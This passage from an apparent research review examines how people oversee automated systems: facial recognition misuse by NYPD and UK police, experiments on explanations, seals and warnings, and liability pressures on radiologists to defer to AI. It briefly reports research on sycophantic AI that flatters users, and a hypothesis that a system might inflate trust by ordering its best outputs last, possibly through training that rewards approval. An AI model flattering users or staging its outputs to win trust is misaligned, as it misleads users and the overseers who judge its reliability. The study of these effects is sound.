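NYPD policy requires a colleague to review a match and a supervisor to approve it before detectives receive it. In about a third of searches by the department's Intelligence Division, no supervisor gave that approval, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), which draws on other news coverage. CaraComp also says that the Facial Identification Section, a separate unit, made roughly 26,000 face analyses in 2025, and that about 8,700 Intelligence Division searches lacked supervisor approval. But 8,700 is about a third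 of 26,000, so someone seems to have applied the Intelligence Division's percentage to the Facial Identification Section's total. The finding that a third of the Intelligence Division's searches lacked approval is more credible than the claim that a third of all NYPD searches did.

The Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, had raised concerns about the same division more than a year earlier. It asked the inspector general to investigate in an August 2025 letter, *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (Legal Aid Society, 2025). In a public statement, the group alleged that a unit within the Intelligence Division was producing matches after the Facial Identification Section had found none (Legal Aid Society, 2025). It questioned where the unit got its photographs, since NYPD policy normally limits searches to arrest and parole photographs.

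If the allegation is right, the extra searches are a problem even when each is done competently. Suppose each search for a person who is not in the photographs has a 5 per cent chance of returning someone innocent. Three independent searches of different collections would have a 14 per cent chance of returning at least one innocent person. A detective who heard about the final, successful search but not the earlier failed ones would probably trust the match too much.

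At a city council hearing in February 2025, council member Tiffany Cabán asked whether NYPD staff had breached the department's protocols. Deputy Commissioner Gerber acknowledged that they had not always followed department policies perfectly, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025). Legislators would need a figure like the inspector general's to judge how common the breaches were.

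Two months later, police arrested Trevis Williams, 36, after using facial recognition to investigate an act of public lewdness in Manhattan. Williams said police were looking for a man 5 feet 6 inches tall, but he is 6 feet 2. He spent two days in custody. His lawyer, Diane Akerman, said prosecutors continued the case even after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. The case was eventually dismissed.

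Further inquiry should reveal an eight-inch difference in height, and noticing it takes no expertise in facial recognition. The supervisor's check might not have helped, because comparing two faces does not show how tall the people are. If Akerman's account is right, the prosecutors were also a poor safeguard, even though they had information the software lacked.

### Over-reliance, poor supervision and missing records

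The British and American findings include two kinds of failure. One is over-reliance, where an officer treats a match as stronger evidence than it is. The other is a failure of supervision or record-keeping, where nobody else reviewed the search or nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

| Case | Promised step that failed | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|
| **Over-reliance** | | |
| Investigators in England and Wales | Further inquiry | HMICFRS, through an inspection |
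| Choudhury's arrest | Human comparison | Choudhury, through a complaint |
| Williams's arrest | Further inquiry | Williams and his defence lawyers |
| **Supervision and records** | | |
| NYPD Intelligence Division | Supervisor's approval | The inspector general, through an investigation |
| Searches in England and Wales | Keeping a record of each use | HMICFRS, through an inspection |

Either kind can occur without the other. A search that no supervisor approved may have found the right person, and the detective may have investigated thoroughly. A fully approved search can still lead to a wrongful arrest if everyone who signed off looked only at the same two photographs. The New York figure is good evidence that staff broke a rule, but it does not show how many matches were wrong or how many officers relied on them too much.

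Poor records make over-reliance harder to find. CaraComp reports that British police do not always log their use of the technology. If an officer arrests someone after an unlogged search, a defence lawyer may never learn that software suggested the name, and an auditor cannot include the case in an error rate. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch also said that people can become suspects without realising why.

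The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found similar weaknesses when it audited five forces. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO made 107 recommendations, including clearer senior oversight, better training and better records of where images come from. The forces met the expected standards in some areas, but the ICO called compliance "inconsistent overall".

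The remedies differ too. Requiring a supervisor's signature would do little to change the mind of an investigator who thinks a match is evidence, particularly if the supervisor agrees. Training could correct that belief, but it would not give an auditor a record to examine. Pete Fussey, a professor at the University of Southampton who used to advise police on facial recognition, stresses that meaningful human scrutiny is already a legal requirement and that the inspectors found investigators taking the computer's suggestions at face value.

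### The police reply

Police point first to the crimes they have solved. The Home Office's 2023 factsheet describes the case of Craig Walters, who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. South Wales Police ran facial recognition on CCTV images and arrested him within 48 hours of the attack, and a court later jailed him for life. The factsheet also cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying someone typically took minutes with retrospective facial recognition and about fourteen days without it.

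This is a serious benefit, particularly when a dangerous person is still free. A shorter search could also leave detectives more time for further inquiries. But the study measured how quickly police got an identification, and individual successes do not show how often other searches led police to the wrong person.

Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said in response to the inspection that policing "remains committed" to responsible use. He also welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". After the bias findings, the council had updated its assessments of the technology's impact and fairness, in line with its legal duty on equality. A New York Police Department spokesperson said the department was reviewing the inspector general's report.

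Police can also cite low numbers of wrong alerts, although the best figures come from live recognition. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live systems in 2024–25 were correct, and that police made 962 arrests. Each of the ten wrong alerts may have led officers to stop an innocent person.

Other police figures depend heavily on the denominator. In a five-month trial of live recognition, police in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces, made 122 arrests and recorded nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny. That is one wrong alert for every 153,000 faces, which describes the risk to a passer-by. It is also one for about every 14 arrests, which is a better guide to how much an officer should trust an alert, though the total number of alerts would be a better denominator still. The campaign group Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police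 calculated their error rate.

None of this shows how often retrospective searches go wrong. A live system compares faces with a watchlist that police prepare for the operation, while a retrospective search covers millions of custody photographs, so it has many more chances to find a lookalike. Officers can check a live alert within minutes because the person is usually nearby, but a mistaken retrospective match may come to light only if a detective, a lawyer or the suspect finds evidence against it.

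The Legal Aid Society has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in New York over five years. Dividing that number by the roughly 26,000 face analyses in one year would not give an error rate, because the society counted only cases it knew about and most analyses do not lead to an arrest. Seven is a minimum, and the true number could be close to it or much higher.

### What happened to public support

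There seems to be no polling from before and after any of these cases, so their effect on public support is unknown, though there are reasonable predictions about it. HMICFRS warned that wrongful identifications "could undermine public confidence in the technology", and Kathryn Stone, one of its inspectors, said that continued support depends on showing that police use it properly.

A week before the inspection report came out, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog. The inspectors found no comprehensive statutory framework for the technology, and said this made it harder for forces to understand their lawful basis for using it. Essex Police had already paused live facial recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

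A watchdog will also need people who know of problems to report them. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the ICO had learned of the national algorithm's bias only the week before. She called this disappointing because the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

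Polling in the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) found that 53 per cent of people wanted rules on accuracy, 35 per cent wanted rules on officer training and 33 per cent wanted safeguards against bias. Accuracy is a sensible priority, but improving it would not ensure that investigators treat a match as only a lead. If public attention stays on the software, police could earn confidence by replacing it while officers keep skipping the inquiries that are supposed to follow a match.

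## Test results, certificates and explanations

The National Physical Laboratory measured the police algorithm's error rate for each ethnic group. An officer who knew those rates could be more careful with matches to Black and Asian suspects. A minister deciding whether police should keep the system needed to know how many false matches get past officers, which a test of the software alone could not show. Explanations and certificates can likewise help one audience without giving another the information it needs, and almost all the experiments on them have tested only one audience.

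### Explanations and wrong outputs

An explanation of an AI output might be a heatmap over part of a scan, a list of the factors behind a score, or a sentence of text. Designers hope that an operator who sees bad reasoning will reject the bad answer. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias.

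Some of these experiments tested clinical decisions. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave heatmaps to radiologists reading mammograms. The heatmaps helped when the AI was right but tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists looked at the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. The overall differences between groups were not significant. Naiseh and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation on people screening chemotherapy prescriptions, and varying the explanation did not significantly help them spot wrong recommendations. When Jacobs and colleagues tested psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, the explanations with the least information were the most misleading.

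Romeo and Conti describe two ways explanations can cause overreliance. People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, or a complicated explanation may use up the attention they need for checking. Adding detail helps with one problem but worsens the other. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance, but only in certain conditions, such as when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to use. A caseworker can check an explanation that two claims share a bank account by looking up the account, but can't do the same with "high risk profile".

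Making people think before they see an AI's answer may work better than explaining the answer. Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose substitute ingredients for meals, and compared simple explanations with designs that made participants wait for the AI's suggestion, ask for it, or decide first and then revise. Compared with the explanations, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions and did about as well when the AI was right. But participants trusted and preferred the simple explanations, and their ratings were negatively correlated with their performance, so an overseer who relied on staff preferences would probably have chosen the less effective design.

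Romeo and Conti looked only for studies of automation bias or overreliance, and excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work. So their selection may make explanations look less useful than they are. The evidence is still strong enough that an overseer should not accept "the system explains its outputs" as a reason to believe that operators catch its errors.

### Warning people that an AI may be biased

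An explanation can also warn people about the AI instead of supporting its answer. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment in which 48 Americans without relevant expertise decided whether to grant parole. They worked alone, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was and against which ethnic group. Half of the recommendations were right. The researchers filled the charts with random numbers, so a chart could not show whether a particular recommendation was correct.

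| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Average gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap to expect from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

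The small fall in agreement was not statistically significant. Since half of the recommendations were right, the figures imply that participants accepted wrong ones about 49 per cent of the time without the chart and 47 per cent with it. The chart made the system harder to use, and participants correctly identified the direction of the bias only 60 per cent of the time.

Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer because the gap between ethnic groups shrank, but the unequal number of decisions is a serious problem for that conclusion. Someone who judges both groups equally well will still get more cases right in one of them by luck, and luck matters more in 8 decisions than in 32. The table's row for chance shows the gap expected from a person who is 60 per cent accurate for both groups, and this gap falls almost exactly as the measured one does. The researchers ran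 a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not distort their results, but most or all of the apparent gain in fairness could be an artefact of those numbers. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether the gain is real.

### Giving reasons to decision subjects

People affected by a decision want an explanation for a different purpose, since they are not checking the system on anyone's behalf. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany official decisions about moving a refugee, allocating a daycare place and admitting a student. Some participants saw a decision signed by a named official, while others saw a letter saying that the process was fully automated. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7.

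Each letter gave either no reason or one of four kinds of reason. In the daycare example, the least informative reason was only that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations". Another letter gave the general criteria. The two most specific letters also explained either that the chosen centres had no places or that the mother might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

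| Reason in the letter | Gain in fairness, human decision | Gain in fairness, automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| What would have changed the outcome | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Why this application failed | 0.82 | 1.22 |

When decisions came without a specific reason, participants rated human decisions more than 0.47 points fairer than automated ones. Specific reasons reduced the gap to about 0.2 points. The remaining difference was statistically significant in the daycare case but not in the refugee and university cases.

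This is good evidence that reasons make automated decisions more acceptable, at least to people reading about someone else's case. It does not show that people can recognise a good reason, because the empty reference to regulations produced about a quarter of the largest gain for automated decisions and nearly half of the largest gain for human ones. Every specific reason in the experiment was also meant to be true. A false one might have raised the ratings just as much, so an agency should not offer better fairness ratings as proof that its explanations are accurate.

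A specific reason can help people challenge a wrong decision, a benefit that the ratings do not measure. A mother who reads that no centre has a place can ring the centres and challenge the decision if one does. The reason "applicable regulations" gives her nothing to dispute. Specific reasons could therefore expose errors that the operator missed, if somebody at the agency deals with the complaint.

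### Certificates and seals

A certificate takes less effort to read than an explanation, which should make it useful to people who cannot assess a system themselves. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let an adviser invest. One group had a human adviser. The other three had software, which came with no assurance for one group, a certificate from TÜV (a German organisation best known for inspecting cars) for another, and a claim of formal verification for the third. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has some property for every possible input, for example that it always recommends a low-risk portfolio to a cautious customer.

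| | Software, no assurance | Software, certified | Software, proved | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Confidence in understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |

Neither kind of assurance significantly changed trust in the software or the amount invested. People in the proof group felt they understood the adviser better than people given no assurance did, although knowing that a proof exists explains little about how the software works.

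News of the investment's result did change trust. Participants read that the adviser had either made 10 per cent a year or lost 3 per cent a year over five years, and those who read of a loss trusted it much less. The result affected them more than a proof that would hold in every case, although one investment is a poor test of an adviser because markets can fall whatever the adviser does.

The certificate may have had a weak effect partly because its limits were stated honestly. Participants in the certificate group also read that certification of the software, called FinBot, "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Anyone who took this seriously would have had little reason to invest more. Real seals seldom carry such a blunt disclaimer, and people can infer more from them than they certify. Tausch and colleagues cite research from the early days of online shopping in which a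 seal covering business and security practices raised shoppers' expectations of the products.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) found that AI seals generally had no effect on trust, but increased it among participants who trusted the issuing institution. This fits Knowles and Richards's view that public trust depends on institutions, but it also means that a respected issuer could increase trust in a system that does not deserve it. Participants understood verification seals the least but wanted them the most. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found that labels had a stronger effect on trust in high-stakes uses, and that they could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about performance.

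Researchers have also proposed a "trust tipping point" to explain the mixed results, but they describe it differently. According to Tausch and colleagues, labels raise trust until a system seems trustworthy enough, and add nothing after that. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes labels as most effective for moderately trustworthy systems and less effective at either extreme. The two versions differ on systems that people strongly distrust, where an undeserved label could do the most damage.

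None of these experiments put the same certificate on a good system and a bad one and let people use both, so they cannot show whether trust rises regardless of quality. There are hints that a label can change attitudes even when the product is the same. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of three scenarios involving car AI, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer) comes closer to the necessary test because it varied the level on a traffic-light label for smart fridges and voice assistants. But the products were hypothetical, so participants could not use one and discover that its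 green label was undeserved.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on AI that tends to flatter and agree with its users. Warnings about this tendency lowered trust in the system's performance by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and moral trust by slightly more, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people. A regulator who judged the warning by a questionnaire about trust would overestimate how well it worked.

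### Demonstrations and the order of errors

Overseers who never see routine cases may instead see a demonstration, and the organisation giving it usually chooses the cases and their order. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the order matters. The study asked 364 non-professionals to act as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. Each participant saw an AI classify 14 images. For some, the AI made no errors. For the rest, it raised one false alarm at the beginning, at the end or at a random point.

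Trust was lowest, at 2.72 on a five-point scale, when the last image produced a severe error, and averaged 3.35 when that error was minor. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." People often forgave early mistakes after seeing the system get later images right. All the significant differences between individual groups were in the military task.

It makes sense to trust a system less after a severe error. It is harder to justify losing more trust because an error came late, since one error in 14 is equally informative wherever it falls, unless there is reason to think the system is getting worse. The 16 groups had only about 23 people each. When Freel and colleagues left out participants who saw no error, severity and timing each still affected trust, but the evidence that a late error is especially damaging when severe became weaker (*p* = 0.08).

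Freel and colleagues suggest that a system could inflate trust by ending on its best outputs. A designer might do this deliberately, or it might result from training that rewards user approval. They did not test this hypothesis. They measured stated trust, whereas Beck and colleagues measured behaviour and found no meaningful effect of early errors. Romeo and Conti review an experiment by Nourani and colleagues that did find an effect on behaviour. People who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, and explanations did not correct this.

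A short demonstration can mislead even when the cases are in random order. A system that is wrong in one case in 14 on average would complete 14 random cases without an error about 35 per cent of the time. An organisation that could rehearse and choose its best run would quickly find a perfect one. An overseer would learn more by choosing the cases, fixing their number in advance and counting every error.

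Asking operators whether a system has improved is not a reliable substitute for testing it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants who corrected the boxes a system drew around objects in images thought it less accurate than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. All groups thought it was getting worse, though its accuracy was constant. In a second task, participants adjusted lists of words that indicated a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. They thought the system was getting better, although it was not.

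### What researchers have tested on each audience

In this table, "outsiders" includes overseers, decision subjects and members of the public.

| Evidence | Effect on operators | Effect on outsiders | Strength of the evidence | Tested on both audiences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of an output | Often raises acceptance without helping people catch errors | Specific reasons make decisions seem fairer, and even empty ones help a little | Fairly good for operators and for fairness ratings; none on overseers' scrutiny | Never with the same explanation |
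| Certificate or seal | Unknown for people using a system at work | Mixed among consumers; may depend on trust in the issuer | Moderate, but mostly from imagined products | Never |
| Claim that a system is well tested | Cadets followed its advice more | Unknown | One experiment | Never; the public sample also acted as operators |
| Warning about bias or flattery | Little change in acceptance of AI advice | Slightly lower trust among chatbot users, with little change in influence | Weak for operators, better for chatbot users | Never with the same warning |
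| Order of errors | A severe final error may lower trust | Unknown for overseers watching a demonstration | Weak | Never |
| Error rate of system and staff together | Unknown | Unknown | None | Never |

None of these experiments recruited regulators, auditors or legislators to act in those roles, so they cannot show whether a certificate leads an overseer to ask fewer questions, or whether a good explanation makes an auditor less likely to inspect the underlying cases. Researchers could find out by hiding a serious fault in a file, giving it to some auditors with a certificate and to others without one, and recording who finds the fault.

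### One document for two audiences

Tate recommends assurance cases, a method from safety engineering. An assurance case is a set of explicit arguments, each supported by evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. Tate thinks the evidence must differ by audience because regulators need to know whether a system complies with the law, buyers whether it is worth the price, and the public whether it will harm people who never chose it. Tate also writes that the explanation that best helps an operator will not generally be the one that best supports a regulator's decision. This claim is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but a simple calculation supports it.

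Suppose a system is right in 95 per cent of cases. It makes 18 errors on 900 ordinary files and 32 on 100 unusual ones. The operator has time to check 200 files, always recognises an error after checking, and never rejects a correct output.

| | Errors made | Caught by checking every fifth file | Caught by checking all unusual files and 100 ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files | 18 | 3.6 | 2 |
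| Unusual files | 32 | 6.4 | 32 |
| All files | 50 | 10 | 34 |
| Combined error rate | – | 4.0% | 1.6% |

A certificate stating that the system is 95 per cent accurate would be true in both cases. It would not help the operator, who needs to know that unusual files cause most of the trouble. It would not help the overseer much either, because the public could face either 40 or 16 errors per 1,000 decisions, depending on what the operator does. A guide to the system's weak points would help the operator, but the overseer would still not know whether staff follow it.

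The overseer's figure must also be measured during real work. Tate cites AI systems for medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs in clinics without improving detection. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know researchers are watching. A laboratory test of system and staff together is better than a test of the software alone, but it may still overstate how well staff check the system in everyday work.

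One summary is unlikely to serve both operators and auditors well. An operator with a queue of cases needs a short warning about the one on the screen, while an auditor needs to know how the organisation chose its sample, how many cases it contained and how many errors staff missed. There is still a good argument for putting both kinds of information in one long document, because separate documents make it easier to tell each audience what it wants to hear, as Austria's employment service did with its job-seeker algorithm.

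It would be better to draw both documents from the same record of cases and let overseers read the operators' version. If that version shows that a third of outputs on unusual files are wrong, an auditor knows to ask for the combined error rate on those files, which an average over all 1,000 could easily hide.

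## How blame and liability affect operators

Overseers can influence operators by deciding whom to blame when something goes wrong. Suppose an AI system flags a brain scan as abnormal, the radiologist disagrees, and the patient turns out to have a bleed. If a jury assumes that AI is nearly always right, the radiologist will look careless for ignoring the flag. Radiologists who expect this have a reason to go along with future flags, even when they think the AI is wrong. Public confidence in AI could therefore make radiologists rely on it more without changing their own opinion of it.

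### The juror experiment

In 2025 Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published an experiment in which 1,334 US adults acted as jurors. The patient or the family was suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants decided only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI. The table gives the share who decided the radiologist had not met that duty, and so sided with the patient, in four of the five versions. The figures come from Cheng and Shroff's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

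| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

In the fifth version, the AI found the abnormality and participants also learned that half of its positive findings are false alarms. Cheng and Shroff report that this made participants less likely to side with the patient, but give no percentage. They also label the first two rows inconsistently, so the lung-cancer figures in those rows could be swapped, though the difference between them is small and not statistically significant.

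An AI that made the same mistake did not significantly protect the radiologist, unless participants knew how rarely it made such mistakes. Participants were considerably more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had disagreed with an AI that was right. In the brain-bleed case, the share who did so was nearly 17 percentage points higher than when there was no AI.

The jurors had some reason for this, because a radiologist who misses a bleed after it was flagged has less excuse than one who had no warning. How much less depends on how often the flags are false. If half of them are, a good radiologist has to dismiss many, and a jury will hear only about the dismissals that ended in harm.

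Bernstein suggests that people often think "AI is magic", and that learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. This explanation fits the false-alarm version. It fits less well when both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, because a system that is wrong about only 1 in 100 of the scans it clears sounds very good. Participants may instead have concluded that the bleed was hard to see. If so, publishing error rates won't always help radiologists. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent could make a dismissed flag look worse than if the jury had heard no rate.

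Mok and colleagues found that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person. This doesn't necessarily conflict with these results, because Mok's participants had watched the model make mistakes, while the harshest jurors here read about an AI that had turned out to be right.

### One reading or two

In a follow-up experiment, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Some read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Others read that the radiologist had examined it both before and after seeing the result.

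The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) when the radiologist read it twice. In the earlier experiment, a similar share (56.3 per cent) sided with the patient when the radiologist did not use AI, so a second reading may remove most of the added risk of being found liable after disagreeing with the AI.

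The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of readings from the effect of their order. Participants may have given credit for a second look, or for an opinion the radiologist formed independently of the AI. The preprint's conclusion is consistent with either. Testing two readings after the AI's result would help show which matters, and hospitals would want to know because reading every scan twice takes time.

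Participants also had no way to tell how careful either reading was, so a hospital could satisfy a jury with a cursory second reading that catches nothing. The arrangement might help patients too, since Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions, including some that made people decide before seeing the suggestion.

### Following and rejecting treatment advice

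Experiments on treatment decisions have found a similar preference for doctors who follow AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, described a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose to about 2,000 US adults. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient always came to harm. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

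Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the US and Germany, with 248 German physicians among the participants. German courts routinely appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion is often decisive, so physicians' views matter more there than laypeople's.

Rejecting the standard dose meant giving the unusual one, so comparing doctors who accepted and rejected the same advice mixes up two things. Sorting the ratings by the dose that the patient received isolates the effect of the AI:

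| | Standard dose, AI recommended it | Standard dose, AI advised the other | Unusual dose, AI recommended it | Unusual dose, AI advised the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Every group rated the doctor higher when the AI had recommended the treatment. The difference was not statistically significant for German physicians judging the standard dose or for German adults judging the unusual one. Among Americans, the difference was 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues rightly stress that the pattern stayed the same, but the difference shrank by about two-thirds. Attitudes may have changed, or the two samples may have differed in other ways.

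Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. The same results mean that a doctor who thinks the standard recommendation is wrong for a particular patient takes a legal risk by rejecting it.

In the American juror experiments, lay participants judged short written cases. They heard no opposing experts and did not deliberate as a jury. Real claims usually settle before reaching a jury, although what each side expects a jury to decide affects the settlement. The results are therefore decent evidence of the liability doctors might face, but they do not show how doctors respond to that risk.

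### The blame threshold

An operator who wanted only to avoid blame could work out when to override an AI. Let *q* be the operator's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong. Let *A* be the blame for overriding the AI when it was right, and *B* the blame for following it when it was wrong. Overriding leads to blame only if the AI was right, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*)*A*. The expected cost of following is *qB*. Overriding is the safer choice for the operator when (1 − *q*)*A* is less than *qB*, or

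*q* > *A*/(*A* + *B*).

If wrongly overriding the AI and wrongly following it bring equal blame, the operator overrides when more than 50 per cent sure that the AI is wrong. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame, that threshold rises to 75 per cent, so an operator who is 60 per cent sure that the AI is wrong will still follow it. If the operator's estimate is accurate, following the AI in 100 such cases produces 60 errors, whereas overriding it would produce 40.

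The threshold depends only on the ratio of *A* to *B*. Doubling the blame for both mistakes does not change it, so a general fear of lawsuits does not by itself give operators a reason to defer to AI.

The jurors' percentages are not the values of *A* and *B* for a single decision. When an AI flags a scan, wrongly overriding it means missing a bleed, while wrongly following it usually means an unnecessary further test, which is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit. The threshold for overriding the AI would be high even if jurors knew nothing about AI, and patients would want that, because a missed bleed does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

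Blame distorts the decision to the extent that it moves the threshold away from the one that would be best for patients. If a missed bleed is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary test, and blame is proportional to harm, the threshold is 90 per cent. In the juror experiment, the AI's flag raised the radiologist's chance of losing from 56.3 to 72.9 per cent, which is about 30 per cent more blame for the same miss. That would raise the threshold to about 92 per cent and change the decision only for radiologists whose confidence fell between the two thresholds. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the same increase in blame would raise the threshold from 50 to 56 per cent.

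By this calculation, the incentive is modest, but radiologists may fear a larger penalty than jurors would impose. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror experiments, says radiologists are under pressure to agree with AI because a disagreement that turns out to be wrong "will be used against you". Baird adds that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests.

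### Whether clinicians change their decisions

There is a little direct evidence that blame and liability affect operators. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The radiologists had no AI the first time. The other three times, they saw AI results that the researchers had invented, 12 of them wrong. The researchers told them either that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file or that the results would not be saved. In the last session, a box also marked the area that the AI had supposedly flagged as suspicious.

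| | Unnecessary follow-ups (8 X-rays) | Missed cancers (4 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| Wrong AI result, deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| Wrong AI result, kept on file | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| Wrong AI result, kept on file, with boxes | 80.5% | 20.7% |

The radiologists ordered more unnecessary follow-ups when they believed that the AI's result would stay on file. The difference in missed cancers was not statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues analysed data from only five of the six radiologists, because one had seen through the cover story. Each follow-up figure is therefore based on 40 decisions, so a difference of 5.5 points is about two decisions.

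The wrong AI result affected the radiologists far more than whether it was kept on record. Unnecessary follow-ups rose by 29 points even when they thought the result would not be kept. Fear of a permanent record seems to have added only slightly to the deference they already showed, although an experiment without real patients or lawsuits could easily understate that fear.

Auditors need hospitals to keep AI results so they can see how often staff follow wrong ones. Hospitals might be tempted to delete the results so that radiologists feel free to disagree, but adding boxes while keeping the record looks like a better approach. It reduced missed cancers from 33.0 to 20.7 per cent, although practice may explain part of the improvement because the boxes always came last.

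There is evidence from real work in tennis, where a ball-tracking system called Hawk-Eye can overturn an umpire's call. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) reports that, adjusting for other factors, umpires called 49.0 per cent of balls in after Hawk-Eye's introduction, up from 42.8 per cent. They made fewer mistakes about balls that landed in and more about balls that landed out. A likely reason is that a wrong "out" call stops the rally, which makes a correction more disruptive. Umpires make their calls before Hawk-Eye does, so they are not deferring to its advice, but the shift suggests that professionals change which mistakes they make when a machine can expose them.

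Other research shows that clinicians worry about liability, but not how they act on that worry. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians feared legal trouble if their assessment of a psychiatric patient differed from an AI's. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" The review *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52 per cent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, and notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images. The claim that AI makes doctors order more tests to protect themselves is an untested hypothesis, according to *Augmentation or erosion*.

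### Accountability that makes people check

Fear of blame can also make operators check an AI's output more carefully. Checking affects how accurate their doubts are, while their threshold for overruling the AI determines whether they act on those doubts. A radiologist worried about a lawsuit could therefore examine flagged scans more thoroughly and still overrule the AI less often.

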